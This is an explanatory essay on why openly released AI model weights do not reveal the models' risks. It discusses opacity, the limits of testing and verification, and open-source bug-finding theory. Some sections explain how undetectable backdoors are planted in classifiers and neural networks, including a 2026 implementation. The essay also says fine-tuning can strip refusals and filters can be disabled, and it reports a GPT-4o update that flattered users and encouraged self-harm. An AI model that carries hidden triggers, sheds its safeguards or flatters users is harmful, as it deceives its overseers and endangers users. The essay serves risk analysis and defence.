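# Why Openly Available AI Models Can Still Have Poorly Understood Risks

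## What an open AI model reveals and what a risk profile contains

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3, is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers (often billions) that are set during training and determine how the model responds. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a controlled service like a chat application.

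Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read all its weights, run it privately, modify it and share copies. Even so, there may be nobody, including the developer, who knows what the model would do if someone tried to use it to cause harm, or under conditions too rare for anyone to have tested. This matters in practice because open-weight models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones. In September 2026 they trailed by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

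### Weights, source code and tests

People write ordinary software as source code, which is a set of instructions in a programming language, often with notes for other programmers. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on AI uses the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as the typical example. Developers can read and change the kernel's source, and anyone can rebuild the running program from it. Large language models, by contrast, develop their behaviour in ways the Initiative calls "often unpredictable and inexplicable", and even their creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably.

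A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In training, a program compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the shifts add up to a model that can translate or write programs, but no person has chosen any single weight or noted what it is for. A programmer can check whether a program deletes files by searching its source code for the instruction, but a list of weights has no such line. Reading 70 billion weights at one per second would take more than 2,200 years and would not show whether the model can help write malware.

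A model comes with architecture code, which specifies the order of the arithmetic, and inference code, which runs it. People wrote both and can read them, but what the model has learned is stored in the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights and behaviour. Developers use it partly to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are a safeguard, meaning anything intended to stop a model from helping with harm. Other safeguards include filters around the model that screen requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off an external filter and can fine-tune the refusals away. People have already made thousands of open-weight text models to remove such safeguards.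 These modified copies, published or used by someone other than the developer, are called derivative models. Users can also weaken safety training by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which well-meaning users did this through small, harmless-looking changes, and they warn that standard tests often miss it.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its result depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to draw it out. The best result so far is therefore only a lower bound on the most dangerous performance that anyone could extract from the weights.

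In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply this to open releases. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which published it in November 2026. They argue that standard tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case, so developers should also simulate tampering, including malicious fine-tuning, to get closer to the upper limit. If real attackers try harder than the testers did, *C* may still lie well above this estimate.

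### Degrees of openness

Most downloadable AI models are released without their training data and training code, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for "a skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that the law forbids sharing, such as medical records, but must describe it in detail. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not.

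That definition is a pass-or-fail test, and OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says it "did not gain support". OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, thinks measuring openness component by component is likely better. The best-known scheme of this kind is *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) from LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, covers the weights, the architecture and basic documents. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and snapshots of the weights from during training. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), the paper behind the specification, describes Class II as the point where outsiders can test a producer's claims themselves.

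Developers of current open models differ in how much they release. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, as an open-weight release without the training data and code. NVIDIA's Nemotron models come with weights, code and a good amount of the data, but not all of it. Olmo 3.1, from the American research institute Ai2, is fully open, which means its weights, training data, training code and documentation are all available. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives Olmo 3.1 a score of 89 out of 100, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 83 and the closed GPT-5 nano 6. The earlier 70-billion-weight version of Switzerland's Apertus also scores 89. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site describes the model's data, code and methods as "all documented and reproducible". Releases like these are the exception. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August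 2026, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires.

More components let outsiders ask more questions about risk.

| Released component | Lowest MOF class that requires it | Question about risk it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | III | What does the model do when someone runs it, attacks it or fine-tunes it? |
| Model card and technical report | III | What uses did the developer intend, and which dangers did it test for? |
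| Inference code | II | What hardware does the model need, and does any filter surround it? |
| Training code | II | How did the developer train the refusals? |
| Evaluation code and data | II | Do the developer's published scores hold up when someone repeats the tests? |
| Training data and the code that prepared it | I | Did the model learn from hazardous material, or from the test questions? |
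| Snapshots from during training | I | At what point did an ability or a bias appear? |

Researchers have already put some of the lower rows to use. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and snapshots to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Other teams used Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical applications and how models reason about drug names. Ai2 has an obvious interest in the value of its own approach, but the benchmark finding did require the training data, because nobody could have checked what the model was trained on from the weights alone.

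None of these examples concerns help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the training data gives only limited evidence about whether a model can provide such help. Casper and colleagues list the link between training data and the abilities a model develops from it as an unsolved problem, including whether a model can learn an unsafe ability from data that a filter has passed as harmless.

Openness standards do not fill the gap either, because they measure what a developer releases. LF AI & Data requires a Class III release to include evaluation results but lets the producer choose what to evaluate, so tests of accuracy and speed are enough. It recommends, but does not require, that the model card discuss risks. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as "a separate conversation". A model could therefore fully meet either standard before anyone had tested whether it helps with a cyberattack.

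### The parts of a risk profile

A risk profile is an account of what harms a system can cause, under what conditions, how likely they are, how severe they are and how sure we are of each. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. In the simplest case one multiplies. For a harm *h* that can arise under a condition *c*,

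risk = P(*c*) × P(*h* given *c*) × severity of *h*,

added up over all the conditions that matter. P(*c*) is the chance that the condition comes about, for example that a criminal group strips the model's refusals and gives it hacking tools. P(*h* given *c*) is the chance that the harm then follows. The model's abilities enter mainly through this middle term. The other two depend largely on attackers, defences and victims, and no file in the release describes those.

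Tse and colleagues divide the matter similarly, asking where people deploy the model, who or what might trigger harm, what the model can do, and how well society could absorb the damage. A risk profile can therefore change even when the model's weights stay the same. For example, a model that poses little danger to well-defended networks may pose much more to neglected ones.

Heron is an imaginary model with 70 billion weights. Its developer has published the weights, the inference code and a model card with scores in mathematics and programming, but not the training data. The table below covers a single harm, an intrusion into hospital computers through a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break the software's security.

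| Part of the profile | Entry for Heron | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Attackers use Heron to break into hospital computers | Security specialists; the release is silent on it |
| Condition: who can run it | Anyone with about 140 gigabytes of suitable memory, or less for a compressed copy | **Read off the release:** 70 billion weights at two bytes each |
| Condition: filters | None | **Read off the release:** the inference code |
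| Condition: refusals | Turns down plain requests for attack code; effect of rewording unknown | Needs tests |
| Condition: after fine-tuning | Unknown | Needs tests on deliberately altered copies |
| Ability to find and use vulnerabilities | Unknown; the card gives only a general programming score | Needs tests with tools and strong elicitation |
| Likelihood | Unknown | Needs the test results, plus evidence about attackers and defences |
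| Severity | From a few hours' delay to deaths | Needs evidence about hospitals and their backups |
| Confidence | High for memory and filters, low for the rest | Depends on how many tests there were, and how good |

Only two entries come straight from the files, and neither shows how dangerous Heron is. A full profile would do the same for biological weapons, fraud, accidents and other risks. It would also include a row for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone deliberately added and that appear only when a secret trigger is present.

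The row on who can run Heron makes the model look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of Heron's developer. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a safeguard, but once one capable team removes it and publishes the result, everyone else can download the unsafe version. The profile therefore has to assume the skill of the best-equipped group that might share its work.

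Some analysts prefer to assess marginal risk, the amount a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If Heron only matches programs that attackers have used for years, it adds little. Bengio and colleagues accept this approach but caution that small additions, each acceptable on its own, can add up over successive releases. Marginal risk is no easier to determine from the model's files, since the comparison needs test results for both Heron and whatever it is compared with.

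### Access, inspection and understanding

The puzzle looks like a contradiction only if one word, "open", has to stand for three different things.

Access is the ability to obtain a system and use it. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them read the system's internals, such as its weights or source code. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access.

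To inspect an open model, someone has to use that access to run evaluations, trace the model's internal computations, and compare the model with its derivatives. Auditing is part of this work. Many organisations use "audit" to mean a formal check against a standard, but researchers who look for hidden behaviour use it to mean an open-ended search for unwanted behaviour that the auditor has not been told about.

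Someone understands a model's risks to the extent that they can correctly predict what it will do in situations they have not yet tried. Anyone may inspect Heron, but that does not mean anyone has. A person who has inspected it may still not understand its risks, because they tested the wrong thing or could not interpret what they saw.

Still, there are good reasons to expect openness to help. Tse and colleagues expect outside researchers to catch discrepancies between a developer's claims and a model's real behaviour. They also expect testers to imitate attacks more realistically because they have the same tools as the attackers. They cite arguments that people find bias and security flaws sooner in open models, which is similar to the old open-source belief that many eyes find every bug. Researchers can start studying an open model without the developer's consent. A closed model may have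 flaws just as bad, but outsiders can study it only as far as the provider allows.

The framework also cautions that this upside is "not automatic" and depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. This is a notable concession, because Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, helped write the framework. Bengio and colleagues write that open release makes it more likely that someone will identify harmful flaws in the first place, "though this is not guaranteed". Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps out many would-be attackers. These requirements also keep out many would-be auditors who might otherwise find flaws.

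Developers also lose a source of knowledge when they release a model openly. The provider of a closed model can monitor its service for patterns of abuse, though it has only a narrow view of what customers do with the output. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer cannot see how they use the model. Open release does allow outsiders to do white-box testing, but whether people learn more about the model overall depends on how much of that testing takes place.

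### Releases that nobody can recall

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, but it cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A host can delete its copy of a dangerous model, which discourages casual users, but copies on private computers remain. The developer can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

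Learning about a hazard is more useful before a model's weights are public. A developer who finds a dangerous ability before release can retrain the model, delay it or offer it only through a service. Afterwards, the remaining options are mostly warnings and better defences. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then wider access followed through a service, and the weights came out last. A staged release allows some of the testing to happen before the weights are published, a step that cannot be undone. The broadest scrutiny, in which anyone can examine the model's internals, can begin only after that step.

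## Why a complete description can leave behaviour unknown

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model and can run it can calculate its response to any particular input, but they have no comparable way to learn from the weights how it responds to all the inputs nobody has tested. Philosophers and legal scholars have described this problem for computer systems in general, and computer scientists have proved that for some systems, no practical amount of inspection can reveal how they respond to every untested input.

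### What a release makes visible

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three reasons why machine-learning systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot tell how the systems reach their results. A company or government may keep the system secret. People may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the system may be so large, and its calculations so unlike human reasoning, that even skilled people with full access cannot follow it.

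Publishing a model's weights removes the secrecy around the components that the developer publishes. Skilled people outside the company can then try to analyse the network, but they do not learn how to do so from the release. The network is also just as large. Heron, the imaginary model introduced earlier, still has 70 billion weights after its release, and its developer had all of them from the start. If the developer's own engineers could not work out from the weights whether Heron would help with an intrusion, publishing the same file does not supply the answer. To find it, outsiders have to do work that the developer did not do, or did not do well enough.

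In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) criticise the assumption that seeing a system is enough to know how it works and govern it. One of the ten limitations they discuss is that people who can see a problem may lack the power to correct it. This applies quite strongly to model weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are openly released.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) similarly argues that, for computer programs that help officials reach decisions, disclosing the source code is often not enough to show that a process is fair. Code is hard to analyse, and an agency could publish one program and run another. The paper argues that disclosure is often unnecessary too, because other techniques exist. For example, an agency can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince a citizen that it followed a rule it had fixed in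 advance, without revealing the rule.

The developer of a closed AI model could in principle prove some facts about it without releasing the weights. But a person who runs Heron on their own machine knows which weights they are running, while the user of a closed service has to trust the provider about this. In either case, someone must first write down exactly what the proof should establish, and nobody has a precise formula for "does not help attackers".

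### Opacity that remains after disclosure

Philosophers usually take their definition of this kind of opacity from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element that matters for knowing the result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce or understand in practice.

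Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. Suppose a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water and printed the results. The printout would contain everything about the water's motion, but a reader would not know where to find turbulence or temperature in it, because these are properties of many molecules together. A reader looking for a model's behaviour in a list of its weights has the same difficulty. Humphreys adds that in some simulations the large-scale patterns appear only when someone runs the program.

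Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a blog essay from June, applies the idea to language models. It calls this opacity "a design feature" of current models and points out that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an answer in real time. Speed is probably the less important part of the problem. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, observes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. A researcher with an open model can also record every intermediate number and spend a year studying them. The obstacle is the number of steps, since checking each one in a long program could take more than a lifetime. Someone who finished might still not see how the steps work together.

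Under Humphreys's demanding definition, a process is opaque to a person who is missing even one relevant element. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right for questions of risk. People knew at what temperature water boils long before they knew about molecules, and a tester may learn enough about Heron's hacking ability to make a sensible decision without tracing its arithmetic. People can therefore still learn about a risk when the process is opaque, but they have to rely on tests or partial explanations because nobody can survey the whole process.

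### Three kinds of transparency

Creel divides knowledge of a computer system into three kinds, and a person can have any one without the other two. An open-weight release provides much more of some kinds than others.

| Kind of transparency | What the person knows | What Heron's release supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs | Almost nothing; someone has to work the rule out |
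| Structural | How the code carries out that rule | Every operation, but not what each one contributes to the result |
| Run | What happened in one particular run, including the hardware and data | Nearly everything, for a user who keeps records |

Ordinary software can lack functional transparency too. Climate scientists build large models by joining smaller ones for oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and add patches whose only purpose is to make the parts work together. After enough patches, even the programmers, who can read every line, may be unable to state what rule the whole program follows.

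Even code that specialists use every day can lack structural transparency. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, and differences between the answers led them to coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Other faults stay hidden without run transparency. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the program would not reveal that this had happened.

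Creel writes that someone who has a picture and the weights of a small neural network could trace the response of every neuron and predict how the network will classify the picture. They would still not know why the network gets pictures right or how much each neuron contributes, and tracing one picture would not tell them much about the next. Creel objects to definitions that call a system transparent when a person can follow a single calculation through it. Under such a definition, a program that is otherwise very hard to understand might count as transparent because someone had followed the one path that immediately prints an error message.

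Open models have their clearest advantage in run transparency. The provider of a closed model can change the weights or the filters without telling anyone, so two testers may be examining different systems without knowing it. With Heron, two testers can check that their files are identical, use the same settings and record everything that happens.

### Too many inputs to try

If nobody knows the rule that a model follows, one alternative would be to try every input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, a prompt of 20 tokens, or about fifteen English words, can take

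100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

different forms. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10³⁵ of them, which is less than one part in 10⁶⁴. Current models also accept prompts thousands of times longer than this.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. A tester cannot safely ignore the gibberish either, because researchers have found strings of apparent nonsense that get past a model's refusals.

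Symons and Alvarado (2016), in *Can we trust Big Data?*, describe a similar explosion in conventional software. Each "if … then … else" statement can double the number of paths through a program. A very small program of 1,000 lines, with one such statement in every ten lines, could have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion paths per second would take about 40 trillion years. Splitting the program into modules helps only partly, because modules that work separately can still fail in combination.

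A program's behaviour can be known even when it has a huge number of possible inputs. A program that adds two fifty-digit numbers also has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, yet anyone who understands addition knows what it should output for each one. Mathematical proof can also show how a program behaves. Symons and Alvarado give it too little weight when they argue that exhaustive testing is the only method truly available for assessing how errors are distributed in software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. They reasoned about what the code does in general instead of running each path.

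The seL4 team could do this because they had designed the kernel with a proof in mind and knew what every part was for. Nobody has a specification of what Heron's weights are supposed to compute. For a system without one, the number of untested inputs measures how much remains unknown.

### What mathematics establishes about checking

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can ever verify an AI model.

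Suppose a checker could determine whether any program ever prints a password. For any program *P*, someone could write a new program that silently runs *P* and prints a password once *P* has finished. Checking the new program would then show whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to Heron. It concerns the set of all possible programs, including those that run forever. Heron is one fixed network that accepts prompts up to a maximum length, performs a limited number of operations for each token and stops at a set limit. In principle, someone could run it on every permitted prompt and list the probabilities of its answers. The theorem becomes relevant only if people give models unlimited memory and let them run indefinitely, since such a system could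 run any program.

For a fixed network, the barrier is the amount of computation required, which is nearly as serious an obstacle as impossibility in principle. Humphreys stresses the difference between what people can do in principle and what they can do in practice, giving the example of a weather model that takes a million years to run and so would be useless for forecasting.

No known method can quickly determine in every case whether a neural network has a permitted input that produces a forbidden output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, when linear inequalities define the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Anyone can quickly check an offending input once they have it, but most computer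 scientists believe that no method can find one quickly in every case.

The difficulty arises because each unit is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can handle easily. But *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

This describes the hardest cases. The same researchers verified properties of networks with 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, because their method could skip most of the combinations. Later tools handle much larger networks when the question is narrow, such as whether small changes to one image can alter its label. Language models are far larger still. Verification also requires a precise statement of the property. One of the aircraft properties was that a certain score stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft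 is distant and much slower. No one has an equivalent inequality to identify answers that would help someone break into a hospital's computers.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Verification is difficult even when nobody is trying to defeat it, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the trainer has something to hide. A bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm plants a backdoor, so that a tiny secret change to an application guarantees approval, and sells this guarantee to customers. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong, because they almost never contain the change.

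Let *h* be a classifier that an honest trainer produces and *h′* a backdoored one. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key, which they can use to turn any input into a very similar input that *h′* classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient examining procedure *D*, the difference

| P(*D* accepts *h*) − P(*D* accepts *h′*) |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the procedure's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. An examiner who receives one of the two classifiers at random can therefore do hardly better than toss a coin.

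A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient examiner with only black-box access can detect it. It is white-box undetectable if efficient examiners cannot detect it even with the complete description of the model, including its architecture, weights and training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that both kinds of backdoor can exist, but in different classes of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks that a developer has obfuscated, or rewritten to do the same thing while concealing how. All these proofs depend on assumptions that cryptographers and computer scientists find plausible but have not proved.

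| Source | Class of model | Undetectable with | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Black-box access | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Classifiers that use random Fourier features | White-box access | Certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random weights | White-box access | Certain faint patterns in random data are hard to find |
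| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that the developer obfuscates after training | White-box access | Hard-to-reverse functions exist, and so does a very strong form of obfuscation |

The black-box result is the broadest and bears most directly on closed models. Outsiders who can only query a model through a service cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind, however many queries they send. Someone with the weights might notice something suspicious, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism of their black-box construction from people who examine the model's internals. But without the key, that person still could not efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

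The white-box results also remove this advantage, but for a much narrower group of models, such as random Fourier feature classifiers. These classifiers pass their input through a single layer of cosine functions with random settings, and training adjusts only how they weigh the results. A language model has dozens of layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks receive.

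Unlike a backdoor in ordinary software, such as the one an attacker slipped into the XZ compression library in 2024, a white-box undetectable backdoor does not consist of instructions that a person could in principle find and read. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions of such backdoors, including one for language models, as "purely theoretical". Developers do not normally obfuscate open-weight models in the way these constructions do, and known methods of strong obfuscation are much too slow for networks with billions of weights.

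Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. A user can add random noise to each input and average the results, which neutralises triggers that depend on very small changes. This works only against changes below a size that the user has to guess, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. A client could also demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the algorithm.

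Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of training, so a backdoor in it would survive. However, a user who tried to fine-tune such a network would find that it learned nothing, which should make them suspicious.

### The 2026 implementation

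The white-box result for random Fourier features had no reference implementation for four years. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, reported building one with two standard Python libraries for scientific computing. They concluded that the attack did not require specialised cryptographic software.

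In the main experiment, the backdoored classifier was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Applying the secret key reversed 86.9% of its decisions, while a random false key reversed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. After the team changed one setting, the real key reversed more than 99% of decisions. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the classifier's behaviour, found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. Comparisons across ten combinations of model size and key size also found no difference.

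The experiment shows that the mechanism works in ordinary software, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody could detect the backdoor. The inputs had at most 128 dimensions, and the mathematical guarantee describes what happens as problems grow, so it may not protect the backdoor from detection at that size. Collins and colleagues did not test the hardness assumption, let an examiner choose new queries in response to earlier answers, or check whether the backdoor would survive further training.

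There is also a problem with how the tests were checked. The check compared two separately trained clean models, on the reasoning that sufficiently sensitive tests should detect some difference between them. None of the tests did, so by that reasoning they may also have been too weak to detect a backdoor. Including a model with a crude backdoor that a good test should catch would have been more informative.

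### How much the worst cases prove

The results on undetectable backdoors concern a trainer who deliberately and skilfully hides something in a model. They do not show that ordinary models are impossible to understand, just as the existence of unbreakable codes does not make ordinary text unreadable. Similarly, an NP-complete problem can have many easy cases. These theorems do not establish whether Heron is an easy case, which depends on Heron itself.

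They also affect some claims about risk much more than others. A tester needs only one successful example to show that Heron can write working attack code, and anyone with the weights can then reproduce it. To rule this out, the tester would have to cover every possible prompt and every possible fine-tuning. Competent people may therefore find ordinary dangerous abilities quickly once they look for them. It is harder to show that a model is safe, or to discover behaviour that depends on a rare or secret trigger.

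Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, argue more directly that ordinary training tends to produce structure that people can discover. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They examined its weights and internal activity and found that it represented the numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometric identities. They then altered parts of the network to confirm that it depended on this method. Recovering this rule, which nobody had programmed into the network, gave them what Creel calls functional transparency.

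That network did one simple task, and its designers knew the right answers in advance. For larger systems, researchers usually settle for partial explanations. LIME, an early method that Creel discusses, makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. A doctor can use it to see which symptoms pushed a diagnostic program towards "flu" for one patient. The formula holds only for cases similar to that patient's, so another patient may need a different one.

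Newer methods look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced chains of internal steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One trace showed the model working out that Dallas is in Texas before it gave Austin as the state's capital. The researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful traces captured only part of what the model was doing. Haiku is a closed model, so only people with Anthropic's permission could do this work. Anthropic has since released tools that let anyone trace open-weight models in a similar way.

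As of 2026, interpretability researchers can fully explain some very small networks and partly explain particular behaviours in large ones. In some experiments, auditors have used interpretability to find behaviour that others had planted. However, no published method takes the weights of a large language model and produces a complete list of what it might do. Better tools could narrow this gap for ordinary models, but they would not detect a white-box undetectable backdoor if its assumptions hold, because such a backdoor is hidden from any tool that runs in a reasonable time, including an AI system that reads weights.

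## How much testing it takes to know a system's flaws

Most flaws in software and AI models are accidents that nobody has tried to hide, but people find them only if they look. Since the 1990s, programmers, engineers and economists have studied how quickly testing uncovers a system's flaws, and whether letting everyone inspect the system helps. They developed their theories for ordinary software, and some of their assumptions fail for open-weight models.

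### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a claim he called Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 2002), he states the law in full: if a project has enough beta testers and co-developers, they will soon pin down nearly any bug, and at least one of them will easily see how to fix it. Beta testers use early versions of a program and report problems, while co-developers also work on the code.

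Raymond gives several reasons to expect this. Each new user stresses the program in a slightly different way. Contributors are self-selected, so they tend to be interested and capable. They need little coordination, because they report to a small core team rather than to each other. Access to the source code makes their reports more useful. Users who cannot read the code usually describe only symptoms and leave out how to reproduce them, while someone who can read it may point to the faulty line. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge".

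Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2006), a blog post from a competitor of Linux, points out that the condition in the full version of the law is not limited to open source. A closed program with thousands of active beta testers may come closer to meeting it than an open program whose code nobody reads.

Robert Glass, a software engineer for more than 45 years, objected that Linus's law, which holds that enough reviewers will find any bug, assumes that people read the code. In *Standing in Front of the Open Source Steamroller*, he writes that volunteers study the code that interests them and neglect the rest, and that nobody has data on how much they review. Most programs serve businesses or scientists, whose staff generally cannot read code. Heartbleed, a flaw that stayed in widely used open software for two years, later became the standard example of code that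 too few people had checked.

Steve Easterbrook's blog post *do many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2009) summarises another of Glass's objections, that extra reviewers add little after the first three or four. It also cites a study of about 160,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge, 25% of which involved only one person, counting both developers and active users.

A simple calculation shows how Raymond and Glass could both be partly right. If each reviewer independently has a chance *q* of noticing a bug, the chance that at least one of *m* reviewers notices it is

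1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

When *q*, each reviewer's independent chance of catching the bug, is one half, four reviewers catch it 94% of the time, and more reviewers can add at most 6 percentage points. If catching the bug requires knowledge that none of the reviewers have, *q* is zero and even a thousand of them will miss it. Adding reviewers helps most when they bring different skills.

### Anderson's equivalence theorem

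Attackers can read published code too. In 2002, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He developed the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

Suppose that a program has many bugs and testers try inputs at random. Bug *i* causes a failure in a small fraction *Eᵢ* of tests. It escapes notice in one test with probability 1 − *Eᵢ*, so the probability that it survives *t* tests is

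(1 − *Eᵢ*)ᵗ ≈ e^(−*Eᵢt*).

A bug that has survived makes the next test fail with probability *Eᵢ*. Adding up all the bugs gives the expected failure rate after *t* tests:

*E*(*t*) = Σ *Eᵢ* e^(−*Eᵢt*).

Anderson's main equation leaves out the first *Eᵢ*, but the proof in the appendix includes it.

After 10,000 tests, testers have almost certainly found any bug that appears once in 100 tests. A bug that appears once in 100 million tests is probably still there, but it adds almost nothing to the failure rate. Bugs that appear about once in 10,000 tests matter most. More generally, after *t* tests, a bug adds most to the expected failure rate if it appears once in *t* tests (*Eᵢ* = 1/*t*), and it then adds about 0.37/*t*. A program that started with *N* bugs therefore cannot have an expected failure rate above 0.37*N*/*t*.

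Anderson argues that in large systems the actual rate also falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. This is easiest to see if the bugs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many that appear between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 tests as between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. The number of bugs per unit of failure rate *ε* is then *K*/*ε*, and

*E*(*t*) ≈ ∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*.

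The constant *K* reflects the quality of the original code. Doubling the amount of testing only halves the failure rate. Engineers had already noticed that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it can run for 100,000 hours between failures.

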